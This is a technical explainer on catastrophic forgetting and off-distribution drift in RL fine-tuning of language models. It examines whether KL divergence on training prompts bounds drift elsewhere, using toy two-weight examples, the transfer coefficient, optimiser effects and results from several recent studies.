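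Suppose every training prompt has features (1, 0) and the reward favours yes. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 0), so training raises $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. If the other prompts have features (0, 1), their answers depend only on $w_2$, so the KL on them stays at zero however long training runs. This holds even though the density ratio is infinite and gives no bound, because the training set contains none of these prompts.

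Suppose the other prompts have features (5, 1), and training moves $w_1$ from 0 to 0.2. On the training prompts, the probability of yes rises from 50% to 55%, and the KL is 0.005 nats. On the other prompts, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. The reverse KL there is 0.11 nats and the forward KL is 0.12, close to the 0.125 the approximation predicts. A developer who applied Pinsker's inequality to the logged KL would correctly conclude that no answer's probability had changed by more than 5 percentage points on the training prompts, but the probability of yes changed by 23 points on the others.

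Weight decay can cause drift even when the KL on the training prompts is zero. Many optimisers include it, and it shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, whatever the gradient. Suppose the reference policy has $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$, so that it says yes to (0, 1) prompts 88% of the time, and the reward favours neither answer. By the time weight decay has halved $w_2$, the trained policy says yes to those prompts 73% of the time, and the reverse KL on them is 0.08 nats. On the (1, 0) training prompts, $w_2$ is multiplied by zero, so the KL and its penalty stay at exactly zero. Raising the KL coefficient would therefore not reduce the drift.

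### The transfer coefficient

In the (5, 1) example, the KL on the other prompts was about 25 times the KL on the training prompts. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a general theory on this kind of ratio in *CFA*. They train vision-language models with RL on one narrow task at a time and try to protect the models' other skills by penalising drift on added anchor prompts, which in their method are random tokens. They therefore need to work out how much a protected task can drift when drift on the anchors is small.

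Their answer is the transfer coefficient:

$$\kappa_S = \max_{u \in S}\; \frac{u^\top F_{\text{protected}}\,u}{u^\top F_{\text{measured}}\,u}$$

Here $S$ is the set of directions in which training moves the weights. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over those directions, of drift on the protected task to drift on the measured prompts. Kumar and colleagues measure drift on the anchors by comparing average token embeddings instead of by KL, which changes the matrix in the denominator but not the argument. The argument also applies when the measured prompts are ordinary training prompts instead of anchors.

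By Theorem 1 in the paper, if drift on the measured prompts is at most $\varepsilon$, drift on the protected task is at most $\kappa_S\,\varepsilon$, plus an error that grows with the cube of the distance the weights have moved. No smaller constant works for every direction in $S$. By Pinsker's inequality, a score between 0 and 1 on the protected task can change by at most about $\sqrt{\kappa_S\,\varepsilon/2}$. In the (5, 1) example, training moves only $w_1$ and $\kappa_S$ is 25. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the bounds are 0.125 nats for the KL and 25 points for the score, and the score actually changed by 23 points.

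If the coefficient is finite, every direction in $S$ that changes answers on the protected task also changes answers on the measured prompts, so drift on the protected task always comes with some measured drift. If it is infinite, training can move the weights in a direction that changes the protected task's answers but barely changes the measured ones. By the theorem, after a small step of length $t$ in such a direction, drift on the protected task is proportional to $t^2$, while measured drift is at most of order $t^3$. For a step of 0.01, measured drift could be a hundred times smaller than drift on the protected task, and this ratio grows as the step shrinks.

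The coefficient ignores directions outside $S$ because training never moves the weights along them. Changing $w_2$ alone would change the answers to (5, 1) prompts but not to (1, 0) prompts, so the coefficient over all possible directions is infinite. Without weight decay, training on the (1, 0) prompts never changes $w_2$, so the coefficient is 25. With weight decay and a nonzero initial $w_2$, $S$ includes the $w_2$ direction and the guarantee no longer holds.

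Unlike the density ratio, the transfer coefficient can bound drift even when the two sets of prompts don't overlap, because it accounts for how this particular network responds to changes in its weights. For example, a training run on chat prompts that contain no code could have a finite coefficient for code. But computing the coefficient requires the directions in which training moves the weights and the Fisher matrix of the task we want to protect, and Kumar and colleagues say they can't compute the exact curvature of every skill in a production model.

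The theory was tested on a network with only 4,810 weights, small enough to calculate everything. The network was given ten skills, each with its own region of input space, and then trained with GRPO on a new task, using three kinds of anchor. Across 150 cases, skills with higher coefficients lost more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but $S$ had been estimated from the movements of the same training runs. When $S$ was estimated before training, the coefficients predicted the loss moderately well, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.63 for two estimation methods.

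### How long the approximation lasts

The Fisher expansion is accurate only for small weight changes. Kumar and colleagues define a trust radius, $\rho^*$, and prove that if the weights move a distance $r$, the relative error of the quadratic formula is at most $u + u^2/4$, where $u = r/\rho^*$. They tracked a 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-2B, through 600 steps of GRPO on a navigation task. The weights had moved 0.21 from their starting point at step 60, 0.41 at step 120 and 0.65 at step 600. The weights left the trust radius within about 120 steps, so for most of the run the bound was not a useful guarantee of the formula's accuracy.

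The formula underestimated the drift on the anchors by only 3–7% at every checkpoint from step 60 to step 600. The error could be larger on the skills that the model might lose, which this comparison did not cover. In the small network, the ratio of drift on a skill to drift on the anchors stayed within $\kappa_S$ for the first 100 steps with two of the three kinds of anchor, but later in training it exceeded $\kappa_S$ by as much as 12 times.

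The paper also includes a version of the theorem that corrects for the measured errors, and this version held in all 8,000 checks. But to apply the correction, a developer has to measure the actual drift on the protected task, which makes the bound unnecessary. For a long RL run, the transfer coefficient is more useful for explaining drift than for bounding it.

### Collateral drift and interference

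Kumar and colleagues divide every weight change into two parts. One part lies in directions that change the model's answers on the trained task, and they call any change it causes in answers on another task interference. The other part lies in directions that don't affect the trained task, at least to the accuracy of the quadratic approximation, and they call the drift it causes on other tasks collateral.

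The drift on the (5, 1) prompts was interference. Raising $w_1$ increased the reward, and those prompts happened to depend heavily on $w_1$. The drift on the (0, 1) prompts was collateral, because it came from weight decay shrinking $w_2$, which the trained task did not require.

Collateral drift barely affects the KL on the training prompts, so the logged value would be about the same with a lot of collateral drift or none. Interference does come with KL on the training prompts, so keeping that KL lower usually reduces interference, although the drift on other prompts may still be many times larger than the logged value.

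The distinction between interference and collateral drift is less sharp in a large network than in the example. With millions of training tokens, there may be few directions that have exactly zero effect on the training prompts and many that have a tiny effect. If a change along one direction adds a millionth of a nat of KL divergence on the training prompts and a whole nat on code, it is interference by the strict definition, but it would look like collateral drift in a training log.

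Collateral drift can be removed without affecting the trained task, since that task doesn't use the directions involved. Kumar and colleagues prove that interference is harder to remove. For any required change in the trained task's outputs, there is a minimum amount of drift on a given other task, and reaching that minimum requires either information about the other task or giving up part of the required change.

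In the two-feature policy, a developer who knew about the (5, 1) prompts could raise $w_1$ by 0.2 and lower $w_2$ by 1. Answers to the training prompts would change as before, while answers to the (5, 1) prompts would stay the same because the two weight changes cancel there. But the policy would say yes to (0, 1) prompts 27% of the time instead of 50%. Preventing drift on one kind of prompt can therefore cause drift on another kind that the developer hadn't considered.

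Whether a network can learn something new without getting worse at other tasks depends partly on its spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with ordinary supervised training. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English if training also penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to its capacity and had to lose some English to learn Spanish. With only a weak penalty, both models reached the target on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. Training on Spanish alone therefore caused forgetting even when the model could have learned Spanish without it.

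Kumar and colleagues expect most forgetting in large models to be collateral. They argue that RL changes the trained task through relatively few directions, and that a few directions chosen at random would seldom matter much to another skill. But the directions aren't random, and assuming they are is least justified for skills that resemble the trained task. When they trained a small text model on arithmetic in which the operators had new meanings, its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 25.5 to 13.8. They attribute the drop partly to interference.

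### Why policy gradients stay close to the training prompts

Weight decay moved $w_2$ in the example, but the reward never did. Something similar holds for any network. The policy gradient is an average of the vectors $A\,g(x,y)$ over training prompts and sampled responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its component in a direction $u$ of unit length satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[A\,g(x,y)\cdot u]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\;\sqrt{u^\top F_D\,u}$$

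The second square root is small whenever a step along $u$ causes little KL on the training prompts. If it is zero, the gradient has no component along $u$. Plain policy-gradient steps therefore start out in directions that change the policy's outputs on the training prompts. If a step along one direction causes a hundredth as much KL as an equal step along another, the upper bound on the gradient's component in that direction is a tenth as large.

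Luo and colleagues make a related argument about individual weights. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, a weight's expected squared movement during RL is proportional to its diagonal entry in the trained task's Fisher matrix, times a coefficient that varies from weight to weight. If the coefficients are similar, the weights that move most are the ones the trained task is most sensitive to.

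This makes the KL on the training prompts more informative than the worst-case mathematics implies. If training moves the model only in directions that affect the training prompts, it can't cause drift elsewhere without also producing some KL on those prompts. This may partly explain why KL on the training task often predicts forgetting in experiments. But the KL doesn't determine how much drift occurs elsewhere. For example, the 25-fold difference on the (5, 1) prompts arose from a plain policy gradient with no weight decay.

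The argument also applies only near the starting weights. As the weights move, the vectors $g(x,y)$ change, and a later step may go in a direction that had no effect on the training prompts at the start. Kumar and colleagues list sampling noise as a source of collateral drift, along with weight decay and rescaling by adaptive optimisers. But a noisy gradient is still a sum of the same vectors $g(x,y)$ from training prompts, so at the starting weights, noise alone can't move a plain gradient step into a direction that has no effect on those prompts. Noise can do this only with an adaptive optimiser or in a run long enough for the vectors to change.

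### Adaptive optimisers

Most RL runs use Adam or its variant AdamW. Both divide each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so a weight with a consistently small gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient.

Suppose the training prompts in the two-feature policy have features (1, 0.01), the other prompts have (0, 1), and both weights start at zero. Plain gradient steps that move $w_1$ by 0.2 move $w_2$ by only 0.002, while Adam moves both weights by about 0.2. The KL on the training prompts is about 0.005 nats in both runs, so their logs would look almost identical. But the KL on the other prompts is 0.0000005 nats with plain gradient steps and 0.005 nats with Adam, which is 10,000 times as much.

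In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, using different optimisers, and counted how many weights differed afterwards. AdamW changed about 9% of them. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changed about 0.01% and reached nearly the same average score. Adding momentum to SGD made no difference to the count, while RMSProp, which rescales gradients as Adam does but has no momentum, changed about 14%. So the rescaling seems to spread the update over many more weights.

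Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may help explain why RL forgets relatively little. But the number of changed weights is only weak evidence about drift. In the (5, 1) example, training changed a single weight.

Kumar and colleagues tested this more directly, though on a tiny network. They trained an image classifier to recognise clothing and then used GRPO to teach it whether digits were odd or even. With AdamW, its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. SGD with momentum preserved noticeably more of that accuracy for a similar gain on digits. They warn against applying this result to large models, whose layers differ much more in the scale of their weights and gradients. Penalising the distance that the weights moved barely helped, leaving clothing accuracy at about 18%. That penalty treats all directions alike, whereas one based on the Fisher matrix of the clothing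 images would penalise movement in some directions far more than in others.

### Weight decay and long runs

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1, AdamW shrinks each weight by one part in ten million per step. That adds up to 0.006% over 600 steps, and halving a weight, as in the two-feature example, would take about 7 million steps. The shrinkage may still matter because it affects every weight at once, but its effect in a short run is probably modest.

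The experiments give no clear sign that weight decay was the main cause of forgetting, and most are single runs. Kumar and colleagues write that removing weight decay modestly improved retention. But when they trained the 2-billion-parameter model on questions about medical images, its largest loss on any other benchmark was 67% without weight decay and 31% with it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the losses were 22% and 8%. When trained on the navigation task, the smaller model lost less without weight decay, but it also learned much less of the task.

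Its effect is easier to see in longer training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language and then fine-tuned them with Adam on text that used only some of the language's grammar rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the missing rules. Their internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps, so the models could still interpret the missing rules when a prompt used them. Eventually the representations decayed too.

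The change in the models' output and the decay of their representations depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Over $t$ steps of Adam, a steady push in one direction moves a weight by about $\eta t$, while random pushes partly cancel and move it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 10,000 steps, that is 0.01 for a steady push and 0.0001 for random ones. The number of steps needed to move a weight a fixed distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for a steady push and $1/\eta^2$ for random ones. The change in output followed the $1/\eta$ pattern, and the decay of the representations followed $1/\eta^2$. When Luo, Lee and colleagues altered the training loss so that the steady push vanished, the representations decayed on the same schedule, which is good evidence that accumulated random pushes caused the decay.

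Strong enough weight decay made the loss of the representations happen sooner, and regularizing the model towards its starting weights delayed or prevented it. The same two stages appeared in a model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French, and its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that.

All of this was supervised training, and nobody has yet shown the same two stages in RL. If they occur there too, a model could keep losing skills long after its reward and KL on the training prompts had levelled off.

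Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reduces forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned English models on Spanish at several learning rates and stopped each run at the same Spanish loss. The models trained at lower rates forgot less English but needed more steps, and below a certain rate, lowering it further helped little. It was therefore impossible to tell from Spanish loss alone how much English each model had forgotten.

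## The finding that KL on the training task predicts forgetting

KL on a new task is often a good guide to forgetting, even though loss on that task can be a poor one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models in many different ways and found that those with a larger KL from the reference policy on the new task had usually forgotten more of their old skills. They call this an "empirical forgetting law". This finding is the best reason to think that a model with a small KL on its training prompts has mostly kept its other skills.

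### Forgetting after supervised training and after RL

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on one of three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry or software tool use. They trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. The mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. They trained other copies on the same prompts with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty.

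The team trained dozens of copies with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs (passes through the data). They then tested each copy on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, which cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and Python programming. As the GRPO copies improved on the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. The supervised copies' benchmark scores fell as they improved, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference when the team tested it on opening and closing drawers.

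They also compared the fine-tuned models' internal representations with the original model's, using random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. The score measures how closely the relationships among the paragraphs' representations match those in the original model, and 1 means they are the same. A GRPO model scored 0.94, and a supervised model with similar accuracy on its new task scored 0.56.

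When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the new task, a quadratic curve fitted the language model results with an $R^2$ of 0.71, accounting for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the remaining 29% to measurement noise, noting that the errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so some of that 29% could be real differences between runs. The typical error is a little over half the spread in forgetting, since $\sqrt{0.29} \approx 0.54$.

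### The toy task

Training language models to completion takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small task, ParityMNIST. A network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs one of the ten digit labels. Any label of the right parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. Many different policies can therefore earn full reward, as with a prompt to a chatbot.

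They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 images from FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and counted any loss of accuracy on clothing as forgetting. Including checkpoints saved during training, each of five methods supplied about 500 data points. Here the $R^2$ for forward KL was 0.96, and it was well ahead of most alternatives:

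| Quantity measured | $R^2$ for forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on digits | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix for clothing | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Squared distance between output distributions on digits | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
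| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The reverse KL, which RLHF logs usually record, predicted forgetting almost as well as the forward KL. The Fisher-weighted distance predicted it poorly, which is surprising because it uses images from the old task and so should track the KL on those images for small steps. The low score may mean that many runs moved too far for the approximation to hold. The comparison did not include the actual KL on clothing images, which can bound forgetting.

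Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL forgets less because it changes few weights, an idea that Mukherjee and colleagues raised. They found that few weights changed because the models used bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small updates. With a finer format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed identically.

In the most convincing toy experiment, the team varied the labels used for supervised training. For each digit, they computed the distribution over correct labels closest to the original network's outputs and used it to generate training labels. Networks trained on these "oracle" labels forgot less than networks trained by RL. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network gave about the same results as RL, and two arbitrary labellings produced different amounts of forgetting that lay on the same curve of forgetting against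 KL. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because the team chose labels to lower the KL and forgetting fell as predicted. The results also make it unlikely that RL has some separate property that protects old skills.

### Why RL ends near the reference policy

Suppose that, for an even digit, the reference policy gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%, so it is right 80% of the time. Two trained policies are both right 99% of the time, and both give each odd label 0.2%. The first still gives the even labels equal probability, 19.8% each. The second gives 95% to the label 0 and 1% to each of the other even labels. The forward KL from the reference policy is 0.43 nats for the first policy and 2.09 for the second. The reverse KLs are 0.18 and 1.55.

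Both policies earn the same reward, but RL tends towards the first. RL trains on responses sampled from the current policy (on-policy training). If the policy outputs 2 as often as 0, training reinforces both answers equally. Supervised training on a dataset that labels every even digit 0 leads to the second policy.

Theorem 5.2 in *RL's Razor* makes this precise by describing RL as two alternating steps. In the first, take the policy's own distribution over responses and keep only the correct ones, a set $S$. For any distribution $q$ that produces only correct responses,

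$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \ln \pi(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the closest such distribution is $\pi(\cdot\mid S)$, the policy's own correct responses with their probabilities rescaled. In the second step, a policy-gradient update moves the policy towards that distribution, as far as the set $\Pi$ of policies that the model can represent allows. Repeating the two steps leads to

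$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,P^*\cap\,\Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always correct. So among the perfect policies available, RL finds the one with the smallest reverse KL, without any KL penalty.

The proof assumes a reward of 0 or 1, a finite set of responses, and updates that are exact or whose errors add up to a finite total. It also assumes that the policies in $\Pi$ form an exponential family in which every response has some probability, and that at least one policy is always correct. The last two conditions can both hold only in a limit, because a policy that gives wrong responses some probability is sometimes wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't form an exponential family, so for real models the theorem describes a tendency.

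The directions of KL also differ, since the theorem minimises reverse KL and the forgetting law uses forward KL. For a single prompt this makes no difference. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of self-distillation, splits the forward KL into a part that depends only on accuracy and a part that is zero when the relative probabilities among correct responses, and among wrong ones, stay the same. The reverse KL splits in the same way, so at a given accuracy the same policy minimises both. To get from KL to forgetting, however, *Denser ≠ Better* explicitly assumes the law, and only for policies that do equally well on the new task.

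A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns one distribution over responses and does not cover other prompts. It helps explain why KL on the training prompts stays small under RL, but not why a small KL there would preserve a model's ability to write code or French. Shenfeld and colleagues write that they lack a mechanistic account of that link.

They did test the role of on-policy training in the language model, comparing four methods on the chemistry task. The two on-policy methods were GRPO and a simpler one that learns only from correct responses. The other two were ordinary supervised training and SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL and less forgetting. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference.

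### Replications with other models and data

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that RL causes less forgetting than supervised training. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested them on the other tasks along with mathematics and safety. Supervised training on the puzzle raised Llama-3.1-8B's puzzle score by 25.5 points and lowered its other scores by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points and the other scores slightly.

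The link between KL and forgetting was weaker. For their two smallest models, Chen and colleagues estimated the forward KL on 100 examples from the new task. Each cell below shows that KL, followed by the average drop in performance on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised, model's own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
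| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Across the 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. The very large values for arithmetic don't explain why the correlation is this low, since the rank correlation is almost the same, at 0.54. In every row GRPO has both the smallest KL and the least forgetting, as the law predicts. But in four of the six rows, the supervised method with the larger KL forgot less than the other supervised method.

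No single KL value is a safe threshold for every row. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested whether KL on the training task also predicts forgetting when models learn new facts from documents. None of their methods used RL. They measured KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with losses in instruction following and mathematics, for two models and two datasets. On invented news stories, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four were negative (−0.54, −0.55 and −0.40) and one was 0.39.

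With only six runs per case, a correlation differs significantly from zero at the usual 5% level only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.81, and none does. The biomedical documents also tended to cause less forgetting, which left less to predict. So these results neither support nor refute the law, and the study by Chen and colleagues is the more informative replication.

### Old and new behaviour in one distribution

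Chen and colleagues explain RL's advantage with a simulation in which the policy is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. Training has to shift the new curve to a target position without losing the old one. On-policy training generally did this, while training on samples from the target alone took probability away from the old curve.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. If training minimises forward KL on new data only, as supervised fine-tuning does, the best weight for the old curve is zero, even when the model already has its shape exactly right. If training minimises reverse KL towards a target that still includes the old curve, the best solution keeps it. The pull on an already correct old curve then depends on how often a response from the old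 behaviour could pass for a new one. For the target distribution, that probability is at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;e^{-\delta^2/8}$$

where $\alpha$ is the old behaviour's share of the target and $\delta$ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. With equal shares, the limit is 0.07 at a distance of 4 and 0.0002 at a distance of 8.

The result supports the idea that on-policy training can leave distinct behaviours unchanged, but two of its assumptions matter here. The first is that the target explicitly includes the old behaviour. An RLHF objective with a KL penalty has such a target for the training prompts, where the optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference policy, but it has no target for other prompts. The second is that each curve has its own position parameter. In a language model, old and new behaviour share weights, so an update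 on one kind of prompt can affect another.

Even in the simulation, RL also began to lose the old behaviour when Chen and colleagues moved the target further from where the new curve started.

### A toy run in which RL forgot almost everything

Kumar and colleagues trained a small classifier with AdamW on the same digit task, and its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%, where random guessing would score 10%. On parity, the network's accuracy rose from 52.4%, about chance, to 98.7% after 20 epochs of GRPO.

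The most obvious difference is the pretraining. Kumar and colleagues pretrained on clothing alone, so their network had to learn the digit task from nothing during GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained on both clothing and digits, so GRPO could strengthen an ability the network already had, probably using features that coexisted with those for clothing. Their network also had an extra input marking which dataset an image came from, which may have helped keep the tasks separate, and they fine-tuned for only one or two epochs. Given these differences, we can't attribute the collapse to pretraining alone.

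The collapse is consistent with the forgetting law because the KL on the training task was not small. If we treat the two parity accuracies as average probabilities of a correct answer, the change from 52.4% to 98.7% requires a reverse KL of at least 0.58 nats on digits and a forward KL of at least 1.38. The run does contradict the broader claim that RL forgets little because it is on-policy. If the reference policy can't yet do the task, even the nearest perfect policy may be far from it.

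This affects how far the results on language models generalise. Mathematics and chemistry questions are common in pretraining data, so those experiments are closer to the jointly pretrained network. Kumar and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues raised this objection to earlier studies of RL and forgetting. Both teams found substantial losses when they trained large models on less familiar tasks.

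### From a prediction to a guarantee

Even a perfect correlation would not bound drift. In the two-feature policy from the previous section, training on (1, 0) prompts raises $w_1$. Across many runs with different step sizes, the KL on (5, 1) prompts is an almost exact function of the KL on the training prompts, so the $R^2$ is close to 1. The same is true for (20, 0) prompts, but the curve is much steeper. When $w_1$ reaches 0.2, the probability of yes is 55% on the training prompts, 73% on the (5, 1) prompts and 98% on the (20, 0) prompts. A curve fitted only to the (5, 1) prompts would not predict the larger change on the (20, 0) prompts.

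The published curves have the same limitation, because each relates KL to scores on benchmarks the researchers chose. They also average those scores. If a model loses 30 points on one of six benchmarks and nothing on the rest, the average falls by only 5 points. Kumar and colleagues found that averages hid severe losses of this kind in large models.

A single KL value also can't show which skill a run has damaged. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the news stories, its mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5, while its score on MuSR, a multi-step reasoning benchmark, rose slightly. The models they tested tended to lose most on the benchmarks where post-training, a late stage of development, had helped most. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the drop after fine-tuning was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth.

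*RL's Razor* does not establish what happens when a developer adds a KL penalty. Its language-model and robot runs had no penalty, and their KL was small because on-policy training found a nearby solution. A penalty that forces the KL down could reduce the changes to the model that cause forgetting, or it could mainly suppress changes that are visible on the training prompts and leave others in place. One of the five methods in the toy experiment was GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1, but a single coefficient on a ten-label network is weak evidence about RLHF. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a penalty in language models and found little difference in most cases.

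### When the KL on training prompts should be a good proxy

The transfer coefficient, the largest ratio of drift on a protected task to drift on the measured prompts, helps explain both the close fits and the failures. For a small step in a fixed direction, the KL on each task grows with the square of the step's length, so the ratio between the tasks' KLs stays the same. The learning rate and the number of epochs strongly affect how far the weights move. If they affect the direction less, runs from one starting model on one new task should lie near a single curve of forgetting against KL, as they did for ParityMNIST.

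Shenfeld and colleagues found some direct support for this in the toy network. They compared each training step with the direction that would most increase the loss on clothing. Steps that caused a larger KL on digits tended to point more in that direction, although the network was training only on digits.

Accurate prediction also requires the ratio to be similar across the directions that different runs take, because a finite transfer coefficient limits the ratio only from above. This similarity is plausible when the runs share a reference policy, training prompts and an optimiser, and when the protected skill depends on much the same features as the new task. It is less plausible when the new task changes, as it did between the rows of Chen and colleagues' table, or when weight decay and adaptive optimisers move the weights in directions that barely affect the model's outputs on the training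 prompts.

A developer can use this finding by measuring the KL on the training prompts and the scores on important old skills in several early runs, then fitting a curve for each skill. In later runs of the same kind, an unusually high KL would be a useful early warning of forgetting. A low KL would be reassuring about the measured skills, as long as the model, prompts and training method stayed much the same.

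## Drift measured outside the training prompts

A curve fitted to earlier runs covers only the skills tested in those runs. In several 2026 studies, researchers trained models on narrow tasks and then tested them much more widely. Luo et al. and Kumar et al. compared benchmark scores before and after RL, which shows forgetting directly. Usama and Qadir counted changed answers, which also shows drift that barely changes the score.

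The plain RL runs in the first two studies had no KL penalty. They show how much drift RL can cause, but not whether that drift can occur while the KL on the training prompts stays small. Usama and Qadir did use a penalty in their main RL experiments.

### Five tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues studied the 2, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images. They trained each model on five tasks in turn: medical images, finding a path through a grid, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. The datasets appeared between May and October 2025, and each has 1,400 to 8,000 training questions. They mainly rewarded correct answers, with partial credit for correct steps on a path.

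After each task, the team tested the model again on all the tasks it had learned so far. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the 4-billion-parameter model under GRPO:

| After training on | Medical | Paths | Geometry | Puzzles | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 71.0 | | | | |
| Paths | 65.2 | 46.1 | | | |
| Geometry | 64.7 | 11.0 | 61.4 | | |
| Puzzles | 63.2 | 11.0 | 60.2 | 74.5 | |
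| Charts | 60.6 | 15.3 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 43.7 |

After training on geometry, the model lost 35 of its 46 points on paths, but its medical score hardly changed. Across the five tasks, average accuracy was 59.3% just after the model had learned each one and 48.5% at the end. The fall was similar for the other sizes, at 11.6 points for the smallest model and 9.5 for the largest. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. With supervised training, accuracy fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. RL therefore caused less forgetting than supervised training, as it usually does, but still caused a lot.

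The team also tested the final models on eleven benchmarks outside the five tasks. Under GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. It lost points on eight benchmarks and gained on three. Its score fell from 68.2% to 47.6% on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, but rose from 56.9% to 65.1% on MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures. The averages for the other two model sizes fell by 6.2 and 4.7 points.

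### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

These losses are larger than those in most earlier studies of RL and forgetting. Luo and colleagues think those studies used tasks that were too familiar to the models. Lai and colleagues, for example, tested Qwen2.5-VL on datasets released two to seven years before the model. A model may retain a skill more easily while learning something else if its pretraining already covered that skill.

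To check whether their five tasks were less familiar to the model, Luo and colleagues measured the probability that the untrained 4-billion-parameter model assigned to the correct answers. These probabilities were generally lower than for the datasets that Lai and colleagues used. This supports the idea that the new tasks are less familiar, although an answer can also be improbable because the question is hard or the wording is unusual.

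The age of a benchmark can't be the whole explanation. DocVQA, a test of reading scanned documents, dates from 2021, yet GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on it from 65.0% to 54.8%. The model's familiarity with the training task may matter more than the benchmark's age, but establishing that would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar training tasks with everything else held fixed.

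### One task and ten benchmarks

When a model learns five tasks in a row, it is hard to tell which one damaged a particular skill. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by training each copy of Qwen3-VL on a single task for 600 steps. They reused the path, medical and puzzle tasks from Luo and colleagues, along with the three model sizes and ten of the eleven benchmarks.

To expose losses that an average hides, they introduced the worst-$k$ curve. For each benchmark $b$, take the relative change in score:

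$$\Delta_b = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{score before}}$$

With the benchmarks sorted from the largest loss to the largest gain, the curve shows the average change over the first $k$. This is the single worst change at $k=1$ and the ordinary average over all ten benchmarks at $k=10$.

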